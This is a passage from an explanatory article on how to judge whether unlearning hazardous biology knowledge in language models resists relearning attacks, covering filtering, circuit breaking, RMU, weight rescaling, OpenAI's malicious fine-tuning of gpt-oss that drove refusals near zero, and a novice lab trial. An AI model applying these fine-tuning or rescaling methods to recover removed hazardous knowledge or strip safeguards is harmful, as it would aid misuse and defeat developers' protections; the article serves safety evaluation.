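A useful comparison on WMDP-Bio requires a model that was never trained on the material but is large enough to learn it. O'Brien and colleagues trained several such models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens came from a final phase with more scientific and instructional text. They also trained a model of the same design on unfiltered data, which scored about 50% on WMDP-Bio.

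To find the text to leave out of training, the researchers had a language model list key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. They treated any training document with at least two of these terms as suspect, which flagged 8% to 9% of documents. The strong filter removed all suspect documents. The weak filter also did so for most of training, but in the final phase it sent them to a small classifier, which let about half through. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the compute used to train the language model. Neither filter measurably reduced the model's unrelated abilities.

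The main alternative to filtering was *circuit breaking*, which trains a finished model so that its internal activity on hazardous text points in a direction unrelated to the original one. Before any attack, the two looked about equally good. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better when the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others.

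O'Brien and colleagues attacked each model by fine-tuning it for two passes through the forget set, or about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as the models with circuit breaking. On the never-trained standard, the ratio for circuit breaking is therefore below 0.1.

O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. The articles couldn't have taught the hazardous biology, so circuit breaking must have left it in the weights. Siddiqui and colleagues applied the same reasoning to image classifiers.

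The comparison isn't quite a worst case because O'Brien and colleagues report the average of four fine-tuning runs, two on all the weights and two with LoRA, whereas the effort needed for recovery depends on the most successful run. They acknowledge that other attacks would probably elicit more knowledge. One of their attacks, which directly altered the model's internal activity, was surprisingly effective against the filtered models on multiple-choice questions but not on answers judged separately. They suspect that it taught the models tricks for multiple-choice tests. The filtered models could still use hazardous facts supplied in the prompt.

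None of this is likely to close a gap of more than tenfold. But the size of the gap depends on what the filter removed, because the comparison model can still learn from any relevant material the filter missed.

### The choice of filter changes the ratio

Hazardous passages also appear in documents about other topics. GPT-2, an early language model by OpenAI, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages. A filter that keeps or removes whole documents must either leave such passages in or remove a lot of harmless text with them.

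Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. A classifier marked medical words and phrases within each document. In one version, called loss masking, the model still received the marked tokens as input but was not trained to predict them. The other version, called removal, also replaced each marked token with a placeholder.

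The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the equivalent unfiltered model used about 1/30 of the compute. In conversation, one filtered model incorrectly said that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did. For each model they used the learning rate that got there fastest, so both sides of the comparison had a fair search, at least over that one setting. They did the same with a model that had learned medicine and then gone through RMU. At 1.8 billion weights, RMU had these ratios to the three kinds of filtered model:

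| Never-trained model | Fine-tuning it needed, relative to RMU | Ratio for RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.5 times | 0.67 |
| Loss masking | 3 times | 0.33 |
| Token removal | 13 times | 0.08 |

The same unlearned model therefore comes fairly close to the standard against one filter and fails it badly against another. Document filtering probably gives too lenient a baseline, because the filtered model still learned from medical sentences in other documents. Token removal may give a slightly too strict one, because it also reduced the model's knowledge of biology a little, leaving it more to learn before it can follow a medical paper. A developer who reports a ratio should therefore say exactly what the comparison model was and wasn't trained on.

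RMU began with a much higher error on medical text than any filtered model, but fine-tuning removed most of that error almost at once. The fine-tuning needed for recovery, as a share of pretraining, fell as models grew, and it fell faster for RMU than for any filter. RMU therefore does worse relative to filtering at larger scales, so tests on small models make unlearning look better than it would be on large ones.

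### Keeping the knowledge in one place

Filters make mistakes, and labelling everything correctly is expensive. *Knowledge localization* avoids some of these problems by steering the target knowledge into a part of the network that the developer can later delete. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve a small share of each layer's weights for that knowledge. When the model trains on text labelled as biology, only the reserved weights change. When it trains on text labelled as something else, the reserved weights are switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. On unlabelled text, all the weights train as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

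Once the reserved part holds most of the biology, unlabelled biology tends to end up there too. Shilov and colleagues measured this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. The model trained on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish, but after deletion its Spanish was only as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish, 0.7% as much.

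The relearning test used models with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. A weak filter removed only the articles labelled as biology, while a strict one also removed those on medicine, chemistry and earth science. The attack trained the model on half biology and half other text until it predicted biology text as well as an unfiltered model did.

| Model | Steps | Ratio to the weak filter | Ratio to the strict filter |
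|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Weak filter | 325 | 1 | 0.93 |
| Strict filter | 350 | 1.08 | 1 |
| Localization | 350 | 1.08 | 1 |

Localization meets the standard against both filters, while RMU reaches only about a seventh of it. The extra 25 steps over the weak filter probably don't mean much, because the localized model was also slightly worse at predicting text in general, and a weaker model can be slower to learn anything. Shilov and colleagues checked this by attacking filtered models whose training had been stopped early to make them as weak as the localized model. In the later part of the attack, the localized model's curve merged with the weak-filter model's. This supports a ratio of about 1, but not a higher one.

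Localization has to begin before pretraining, so it can't help with a model that already exists. It also slowed the learning of general knowledge by 5% or 6%. The models were tiny by current standards and too small for WMDP to give meaningful results, so Shilov and colleagues measured prediction error instead of correct answers.

### The case for the standard

A never-trained model has nothing in its weights that makes recovery easier, so the standard requires the most that removal could achieve. If an unlearned model has a ratio of 0.1, better unlearning could in principle make recovery take ten times as much effort, but once the ratio is 1, further removal can't raise it.

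An open-weight model can meet the relative standard, unlike the absolute one, because a properly filtered model meets it by definition. Distillation and localization have come close to meeting it in small experiments. RMU and circuit breaking fall far short in most comparisons, so the relative standard can distinguish between methods that would all fail the absolute one.

The comparison controls for what a model can learn from the attacker's data, because the never-trained model learns just as much from the same data. Any difference between the two counts therefore comes from the unlearned model's head start.

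The ratio need not change when training gets faster. If a new method trains both models five times as fast, the model that never learned the material needs 120 steps instead of 600, and an unlearned model needs 12 instead of 60, so the ratio is still 0.1.

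## What the never-trained comparison can and cannot show

Evaluators can mean different things by "never trained", and which meaning they choose can determine whether the same unlearned model's ratio is above or below 1. Rosati and colleagues showed this in a small experiment with BERT-Tiny, a miniature version of a Google language model from 2018. They trained it to sort news articles into four categories, then made it unlearn two of them, world news and business, while it kept sorting sport and science. Its accuracy on world and business articles fell from 92% to 53%, about the same as guessing between the two.

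The researchers then counted how many training steps each of three models needed to sort at least 75% of those articles correctly with a low prediction error. They used the best of three learning rates.

| Starting point | Steps |
|---|---|
| Pretrained BERT-Tiny, not yet taught any categories | 75 |
| Unlearned BERT-Tiny | 252 |
| The same network with random weights | More than 1,000 |

The unlearned model easily meets the never-trained standard when compared with the pretrained model (a ratio of 3.4) but fails when compared with random weights (a ratio of at most about 0.25).

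Neither comparison is quite right. A true never-trained model could already sort sport and science articles. The pretrained model could not, scoring 34% on those categories against 96% for the unlearned model. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and can't rule out that BERT's original training text covered similar material. They conclude only that general pretraining can make a new task quick to learn.

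### Leaky filters and unequal training

For a large language model, the realistic never-trained comparison is a model pretrained on filtered text, but filters miss some documents. In tests on labelled documents, the keyword filter that O'Brien and colleagues built caught about 98% of the hazardous ones. If a training set held 100,000 such documents, the filtered model would still be trained on about 2,000 of them. Missing even a small share can matter. When Shilov and colleagues filtered Spanish out of a collection of children's stories, the model's error on Spanish dropped quickly once a few Spanish stories got past the filter.

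It is hard to tell how much a filtered model learned this way. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the WMDP-Bio questions with obvious shortcuts, and the strongly filtered model scored about 35% on the rest, where guessing would score 25%. But when the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others, it scored 24%. The extra ten points in the first test could come from leftover biology knowledge or from skill at multiple-choice tests.

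A leak in the filter always makes the baseline more lenient. An unlearned model that fails against a leaky baseline would therefore fail by more against a clean one, but passing against a leaky baseline proves little. Random weights are a much stricter baseline, so a pass is impressive, while a failure proves little.

The two models should also have had the same amount of training. Lee and colleagues replaced the Korean text they left out of their comparison model's training with extra English, and O'Brien and colleagues repeated some of the remaining text until the filtered models had also been trained on 550 billion tokens. A comparison model with less training would be weaker in general and probably slower to learn anything, which would make unlearning look worse than it is.

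### One training step from zero information

A model that holds no information about a subject can still learn it with very little training. Rosati and colleagues show this with an even simpler version of their two-weight model. It has a single weight $a$ and outputs $ax$, and the right answer is again $x$. At $a = 0$ the output contains no information about the answer, yet one training step of size 1 takes $a$ to 1 and the error to zero.

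Whether unlearning set the weight to zero or the weight started there and was never trained on relevant data, the model recovers in one step. The ratio is therefore 1 and the unlearned model meets the standard, although neither model would delay an attacker. The task is this easy because the input already contains the answer and the model only has to pass it on. A language model that knows a lot of general virology might be in a similar position with a specialised topic within it.

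Models that hold equally little information can also take very different numbers of training steps. Rosati and colleagues built fourteen versions of a news classifier on top of Pythia-160M, a small open-weight language model. All fourteen gave the same output, whatever the article. They differed only in a factor $s$ that scaled the signal reaching the part the attacker could train.

| $s$ | Steps to 70% accuracy |
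|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.0625 | 31 |
| 0.02 | 306 |
| 0.015 | More than 500 |

Scaling the signal by $s$ multiplies the learning speed by $s^2$, so an attacker can restore the original speed by dividing the learning rate by $s^2$. For $s = 0.02$, the attacker would multiply the learning rate by 2,500. An evaluator who used one learning rate throughout would have found a 306-fold difference in the training needed for recovery that was unrelated to the knowledge stored in the models.

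The opposite mistake is also possible, because a model can take as long to relearn a fact as one never trained on it and still contain that fact. In another of their examples, a single weight $\theta$ starts at zero. Training moves it halfway towards a secret answer, which is either 1 or −1, and then ten steps on harmless data each halve it, leaving it at about 0.0005 or −0.0005. If each relearning step also closes half the remaining distance, both this model and one still at zero need five steps to bring the squared error below 0.001. The ratio of their relearning times is 1, yet the sign of the first model's weight still reveals the secret.

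The full never-trained standard would catch this because it allows every attack, including reading the sign, but a test that only compares fine-tuning runs would miss it. So when the attacker doesn't have the answer, as with a private address, a test that withholds the answers is still necessary even if the ratio is 1.

### Rescaling the filtered model

The number of steps also depends on how the weights express what a model does. Take the two-weight model that outputs $pqx$. With both weights at 1 it outputs $x$, and it does the same with $p$ at 10 and $q$ at 0.1. Now suppose that an attacker wants the output to be $1.1x$. The slope for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so a small training step changes the output in proportion to

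$$p^2 + q^2.$$

This is 2 for the first pair of weights and about 100 for the second, so the second model learns about 50 times as fast at the same learning rate. Large networks also contain groups of weights that someone can rescale against each other without changing any output. Rescaling them takes one quick pass over the weights and no data.

An attacker can therefore pick the most convenient of many equivalent models. If $\theta'$ stands for any equivalent set of weights within reach, $r(\theta')$ for the cost of converting to it and $T(\theta')$ for the cost of ordinary fine-tuning from there, then

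$$C_a(\theta) \le \min_{\theta'} \left[\, r(\theta') + T(\theta') \,\right].$$

Rosati and colleagues tested how this affects the comparison between filtered and unfiltered models. They trained the strongly filtered model and the unfiltered one from O'Brien and colleagues on 1,173 WMDP-Bio questions each, for one pass of 293 steps, and kept another 100 questions for testing. They also rescaled the filtered model to learn faster and the unfiltered model to learn more slowly.

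| Model | Steps to 60% on training questions | Final accuracy, training questions | Final accuracy, test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, sped up | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, slowed down | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

On the training questions, the filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one. Rosati and colleagues write in their introduction that the tamper resistance O'Brien and colleagues found is "simply artifacts of the parameterization chosen to represent the model".

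The experiment doesn't support a claim that strong, mainly because nobody sped up the unfiltered model. A worst-case comparison needs the fastest version of both models, and the unfiltered model might have pulled ahead again with the same treatment.

The match was also measured on questions whose answers the attack supplied, so some of it may be memorisation. On the test questions, the filtered model remained six points behind. With 100 questions, each score has a sampling error of about five points, so the true gap might be close to zero or twice as large.

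Each figure in the table comes from three runs, and the work is a preprint. The attack was short compared with the 10,000 steps O'Brien and colleagues used, and it used plain gradient descent, the simplest training algorithm. The mathematics covers only that algorithm, and Rosati and colleagues say that other algorithms need separate analysis. Later in the paper, they more carefully limit their conclusion to these runs and this budget.

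Still, rescaling raised the filtered model's test score by almost nine points without changing its behavior at release. Evaluators who attack only the released weights can therefore overestimate how hard a never-trained model is to teach. If the never-trained model needed 600 steps as released but only 400 after rescaling, an unlearned model that needs 60 steps would have a ratio of 0.15 instead of 0.1. That model would still fail badly, but one with a ratio of 0.8 before rescaling could pass.

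### Ratios above 1

The same rescaling has a much larger effect on the unlearned BERT-Tiny. Rosati and colleagues found that, in one run, the model needed 280 steps to recover before rescaling and only 25 after. The ratio of its recovery steps to the pretrained model's 75 fell from 3.7 to 0.33, although rescaling didn't change the model's answers before the attack.

This is a single run, and again the researchers didn't rescale the comparison model, so 0.33 isn't a fair ratio either. But the run does show that most of the apparent resistance came from how the weights happened to be scaled. A developer who published the 3.7 figure would have been claiming credit for an obstacle that an attacker could remove with almost no effort.

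Ratios above 1 may also depend on the data. *UNO* (2025) compared unlearned image generators with retrained ones after an attack of 50 training steps on 20 examples. Every unlearned model produced fewer of the forgotten images than the retrained model did on handwritten digits, but more on photographs of celebrities. Since removal alone can't take a ratio above 1, something else must have caused the result on digits. *UNO* reports only one run of the attack, so chance may also have played a part.

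Rescaling produced an elevenfold change, which is a reason to be cautious about low ratios too. The tenfold gap between filtering and circuit breaking would be weaker evidence if it depended only on step counts, but the test with unrelated Wikipedia articles separately supports it.

### Attacks that hide the difference

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) show in *Distance Is Not Enough* how much the comparison depends on the attack. They used Llama-3.2-1B and TOFU, a set of questions about fictional authors, a tenth of whom the model was to forget. With TOFU, producing a never-trained model takes little compute, because it only requires fine-tuning an existing language model on the other authors.

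They scored each model by *extraction strength*. If an answer has $n$ tokens and the model has to see the first $k$ of them before it can complete the rest correctly, the score is

$$1 - \frac{k}{n}.$$

A model that needs 15 tokens of a 20-token answer scores 0.25, and one that needs no help scores 1. The attacks trained on both the forgotten and the retained authors. AdamW and Adagrad are training algorithms that adjust the step size for each weight. RMU and NPO are unlearning methods.

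| Attack | Retrained | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Plain gradient descent, rate $10^{-4}$ | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| AdamW, rate $10^{-5}$ | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| AdamW, rate $10^{-4}$ | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Adagrad, rate $10^{-4}$ | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| AdamW, rate $10^{-5}$, ten passes | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

Plain gradient descent recovered nothing from any model, including the retrained one. An evaluator who tried only this attack would have found no sign that the unlearned models were easier to teach, and might have wrongly concluded that RMU met the standard. One pass with AdamW at the lower rate shows that RMU did not meet it. Plain gradient descent can work, since Rosati and colleagues raised WMDP-Bio scores with it, but it was far too weak at this setting.

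An attack that is too aggressive also hides the difference. At the higher rate, AdamW damaged every model. The retrained model's score on retained material fell from 0.59 to 0.45, and RMU's extraction strength ended only 0.02 above the retrained model's. Adafactor, another algorithm, did even more damage.

The result also depends on the attacker's data. One pass through only the forgotten authors left RMU at 0.04, while one pass through all the authors raised it to 0.46, probably because the forgotten authors provide only about 50 training steps. If so, the 0.04 reflects the length of the attack rather than the state of the model.

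Chen and colleagues exclude the weakest attacks by ignoring any setting in which no model recovers much. That is a sensible minimum, but a worst-case comparison should also use the best attack on each model separately. Across the learning rates they tried with one pass of AdamW, the best attack on RMU reached 0.61 and the best on the retrained model reached 0.14. These results come from different learning rates, so no single learning rate would have produced both.

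### Reading from the prompt

A filtered model meets the never-trained standard by definition, but it can still use hazardous text supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 new multiple-choice questions based on abstracts of biology papers. They had a language model write questions that experts could answer from memory and that non-experts could answer easily with the abstract but not without it. The model under test received only the question in the closed-book version and both the question and the abstract in the open-book version.

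The filtered models and the unfiltered model all did well when the prompt included the abstract. Filtering had removed facts but not the ability to read a scientific abstract and pick out what matters.

Models with circuit breaking did much worse on the open-book test, because the method disrupts how a model processes hazardous text wherever that text comes from. Circuit breaking is therefore a better defense than filtering here, although it is weaker against fine-tuning. Combining the two gave some protection against both threats, but no model withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned it and then supplied the abstract.

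O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document can usually read it without a model's help, which limits the harm. The help might matter more if the material is scattered over many papers or hard for a beginner to understand. A ratio of 1 doesn't measure how much the model helps in either case, because the comparison model can read just as well.

The standard also concerns knowledge rather than behaviour. Filtering out toxic text has worked less well than filtering out biology text. In earlier work by other groups, safety-trained models that had seen less toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that facts are easy to withhold because they come from few documents, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or to go along with a harmful request.

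### When there is no twin

For most large models, nobody has trained a matching model without the target knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues needed about 15,600 chip-hours to train each of theirs, or five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips, and a $476,000 contract covered all their pretraining. Their models have 6.9 billion weights and were not meant to compete with the best models of that size. A model with ten times as many weights, trained on ten times as much text, would take roughly 100 times the compute, or about 1.6 million chip-hours. Outside evaluators usually couldn't train a matching model even if they could afford the compute, because they don't have the developer's training data.

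One substitute is to train two small models, one with the target material and one without. The developer applies the unlearning method to the first and assumes that the ratio will be similar at full size. The experiments with Korean and with Wikipedia biology used this approach, with models of 100 million and 254 million weights.

The ratio changes with model size. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, RMU fell further behind filtering as models got larger, so a ratio measured on a small pair probably makes unlearning look better than it would on a larger pair. Small models may also know too little to be worth testing. Rathi and Radford tested models with fewer than 1.8 billion weights on medical exam questions, but even the unfiltered models scored too low to show whether filtering had made a difference.

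Developers can also use a pair of models that someone else has trained. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered and unfiltered models partly so that others could test unlearning on them. A developer could apply an unlearning method to the unfiltered model, attack the result and compare it with the filtered one. This gives a proper ratio for the method at a useful model size, but the developer's own model may be larger, contain more biological knowledge and respond differently to the same method.

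Testing on invented facts, as TOFU does, takes less compute. But Deeb and Roger's warning about facts taught by fine-tuning applies here. An unlearning method that passes on invented authors may not pass on virology learned in pretraining.

The last substitute uses only the unlearned model. The evaluator picks a topic that can't have been in its training data, such as research published after training ended, and measures how long the model takes to learn it. Suppose the model relearns the hazardous biology in 60 steps but needs 600 for the new topic. If the topics are equally hard, the estimated ratio is 0.1. Any general damage from unlearning slows learning on both topics, so it largely cancels out of the ratio, which isn't true of a comparison with a separate model.

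The estimate is accurate only if the two topics are equally hard to learn. The evaluator has to match the kind of fact and the form of the training text, since both affected how well models learned in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. Background knowledge is harder to match. A model that knows a lot about viruses may learn a new virus paper quickly and a new paper on an obscure mineral slowly, even if both contain the same number of facts. If the new topic is twice as hard to learn as the biology would be for an otherwise identical model never trained on it, the estimate of 0.1 should have been 0.2.

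An evaluator could check how well the two topics match by teaching both to a small model whose training data excluded them, then correcting for any difference. The correction would come from a small model and so might be inexact, but a method with an estimated ratio of 0.1 would still fail even if the correction were off by a factor of two or three. If the estimate were near 1, an error of that size would make it unclear whether the method had passed.

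## Comparing recovery with getting the knowledge elsewhere

The never-trained standard compares one model with another, but people who want hazardous knowledge don't have to get it from the model under test. They can search the web, read textbooks or pay an expert. They can also download a different open-weight model or train their own. Under the *alternative-source standard*, unlearning is robust if recovering the target knowledge from the released model costs at least as much as the cheapest of these other routes. If that route costs $O_a$, the standard requires

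$$C_a(\theta) \ge O_a.$$

Recovering the knowledge from the model and getting it elsewhere have to be compared in money or working time. Training steps don't work as the unit because library research doesn't involve any. The total for recovery has to include finding the text for the attack as well as running it.

The impossibility argument doesn't rule out this standard. Recovery never costs more than training a model from random weights, but that training doesn't require the released weights. It therefore counts as one of the other routes, and $O_a$ can't exceed its cost either. Training from random weights is rarely the cheapest route. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of training Meta's Llama 2 models at around $6 million.

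When the training data is the only source of the knowledge, as it might be for a customer's home address, $O_a$ is infinite and the alternative-source standard becomes the absolute standard.

### When the two relative standards disagree

A model can pass either relative standard and fail the other. Suppose one model has unlearned some virology found in a common textbook, and another has unlearned a specialised technique that beginners can normally learn only by paying an expert.

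| Target knowledge | Unlearned model | Never-trained model | Cheapest other source | Never-trained standard | Alternative-source standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook virology | $50 | $200 | $20 | Fails | Passes |
| Specialised technique | $200 | $200 | $5,000 | Passes | Fails |

Unlearning worked poorly on the textbook virology, since the weights still give an attacker a head start worth $150, but nobody needs that head start when the book costs $20. Unlearning worked as well as it could on the specialised technique, yet the release lets people get for $200 something that used to cost $5,000.

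An attacker must already have text about the technique to run the attack, but getting the technique elsewhere could still cost $5,000, because a beginner who can't understand the papers would have to pay an expert to explain them. The relearned model explains them for less. Better removal wouldn't help, because relearning the technique already costs as much as teaching it to a model that was never trained on it. The developer could instead keep the weights private or remove more of the surrounding science, since any model is harder to teach without it.

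The easiest route to the knowledge also depends on the attacker. A virologist may already know what is in the textbook, while a programmer with no background in biology might find a relearning attack easier than a textbook. Averaging over attackers could hide the risk from people like the programmer, so the standard has to hold for each kind of attacker the developer is worried about.

Sharing makes the relative standard even harder to pass, because attackers can copy relearned weights for almost nothing. If ten people split the $50 for the virology model, each pays $5, which is less than the $20 for a book, so the model no longer passes. It would pass again if the book also circulated as a free file. An expert's time can't be copied, so one relearned copy could make the most difference for knowledge that people can otherwise get only from experts.

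### Marginal risk

The same comparison is common in debates about releasing models, where it usually concerns harm instead of cost. *Marginal risk* is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models, the internet and other sources already allow. Kapoor and colleagues built a framework for assessing it, in six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
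2. Establish how large the risk already is without open-weight models.
3. Establish what defences already exist, such as spam filters or laws.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Estimate how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied these steps to seven published studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found six of them incomplete. They argue that none of the six by itself shows an increase in risk, though they don't claim the studies are wrong. For instance, a language model may give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but that adds little risk if the same information is on Wikipedia.

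Using this framework in February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues reached very different conclusions about two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk low for finding flaws in software, because attackers had long had automated tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. They expected such judgements to change as models improved. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People could already make such pictures with image-editing software, and one automated service had produced more than 100,000, but open-weight image models let people without any skill make pictures of a particular person, and the existing defences couldn't stop them.

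The alternative-source standard covers only part of this analysis. It leaves out defences, so a model could fail it and still add little risk if, for example, companies that make DNA to order refuse dangerous requests. It can also make a release look safer than it is, because the cheapest route may not be the most discreet. An expert might call the police, and a company that hosts a model can watch for misuse, but nobody sees what people do with a model on their own computer. An attacker might pay $50 to recover the knowledge privately even if a less private source costs $20. A comparison in money should therefore include an amount for the risk of getting caught.

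The result also depends on the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with the world as it is or with a hypothetical one, such as a world where the same model is available only through its developer's website. They warn against assuming that the hosted version would be safe, since users can get around its safeguards too.

Even a complete analysis of marginal risk doesn't settle whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues point out that their framework provides no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits and can't cover risks nobody has thought of.

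### How OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other models

The most detailed published comparison of this kind is OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's researchers tried to make a near-final version as dangerous as they could, which they call *malicious fine-tuning*, and compared the result with models people could already use. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

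The researchers trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. A first round rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, and its refusals fell to nearly zero. For biology, they then trained it to answer questions while browsing the web. The training data included WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, and laboratory protocols containing errors that another model had inserted for gpt-oss to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 puzzles that require breaking into a practice system.

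OpenAI compared the biology model with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with its o3 model, which was available only as a hosted service. It used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests, to approximate what attackers might get from the public version with clever prompts.

| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
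| Unwritten laboratory know-how | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Long answers about creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Faults in experts' own protocols | Worse | Clearly better |

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek with browsing. In cybersecurity it scored below o3, and no model could get through a simulated network without hints.

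Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to what people could do in biology but wouldn't substantially advance it. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. OpenAI had rated o3 below the level at which a model gives beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats, so comparing the model with o3 also checked the absolute level of danger.

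Wallace and colleagues fixed a generous budget and compared how capable the models became, whereas the alternative-source standard fixes a level of capability and compares the costs of reaching it. The difference matters if attackers have much less money than that budget, because a model that matches other models after a million dollars of training might be far ahead of them after a hundred dollars.

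The comparison was also uneven, because the researchers fine-tuned only their own model. They acknowledge that this underestimates the worst that the other open-weight models could do. It makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to those models than it is, so it strengthens a finding of low marginal risk. Other weaknesses make gpt-oss look less dangerous and so weaken that finding. The training sets were fairly small, the tools were simple, and OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data without testing what would happen if an attacker put it back.

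That last gap is the most relevant to unlearning. OpenAI had removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. To see whether the halving mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained on the full datasets, and found no noticeable difference in biology. Most of the gain from malicious fine-tuning came from ending refusals and from browsing. The attack therefore mainly brought out what the model could already do and let it look up the rest. If a model can look up the missing facts, an attacker may never need to train them back in, and the difficulty of doing so would matter less.

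### Measuring help against the internet alone

Test scores compare models with each other, so to find out whether a model is more useful than a search engine, researchers have to give both to people and see what they manage to do. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*) did this in a real laboratory with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience.

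The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without language models and 77 to use the internet and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with their safety filters off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them protocols or told them which materials to use. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

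The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Four people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

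The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group would finish. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Anyone claiming that a release adds little risk has to use the upper end of the interval, not the middle. Suppose a developer will accept at most a doubling of novices' success rate. The trial's estimate of 0.79 is well below that limit, but its interval extends to 2.62, so it doesn't support the claim. The developer would need a larger trial or easier tasks.

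Other results point to a modest benefit. In growing cells, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the group without, but the difference was just short of statistical significance. The researchers also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and for all but one step, more people completed it with models than without. In an analysis added afterwards, they pooled the tasks and estimated that models raise success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

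The models were worst at designing DNA, where they often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to handle them. For this kind of practical skill, these beginners had a free alternative that was at least as good as a model.

The trial gives a rough upper limit on how much unlearning could reduce novices' success. None of the models had gone through unlearning, and removing their biology knowledge could at best lower their users' success rate to that of people with only the internet. If models give novices little extra help, even perfect unlearning can't protect much against novices.

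But the trial tested novices using mid-2025 models as their makers supplied them. Hong and colleagues warn that their results don't estimate the worst case. An experienced attacker might ask better questions, spot wrong answers and fine-tune an open-weight model for the task. Newer models may also make fewer mistakes with DNA. The trial also gave participants a working laboratory, so it didn't test whether they could set one up.

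### The comparison in company rules and the EU code

Comparisons with other models already affect what developers have to do. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out how makers of general-purpose AI can comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and the European Commission says the safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models.

The text published in July 2025 exempts a model from some requirements if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and there must be no other known difference that materially raises the risk. A model that qualifies needs no independent outside evaluation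 for that risk.

The reference model must either have been on the market before the code came out or have gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The developer must also know enough about it and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A company therefore can't justify a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's dangerous one.

Low benchmark scores would be weak evidence for an unlearned model, because a short relearning attack could raise them above the reference model's. Elsewhere the code requires evaluators to get as much out of a model as likely misusers could, and mentions fine-tuning as one technique. The comparison with the reference model would mean little unless evaluators applied that requirement there too.

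Another clause in the code is much closer to the alternative-source standard. Signatories must protect their unreleased weights against theft, but a model is exempt if it is less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief could get something better for free. Unlike the similarly-safe rule, this exemption isn't tied to a particular risk, and the downloadable model doesn't have to be safe. A model that is weaker overall but unusually good at virology might qualify, depending on how people read "less capable".

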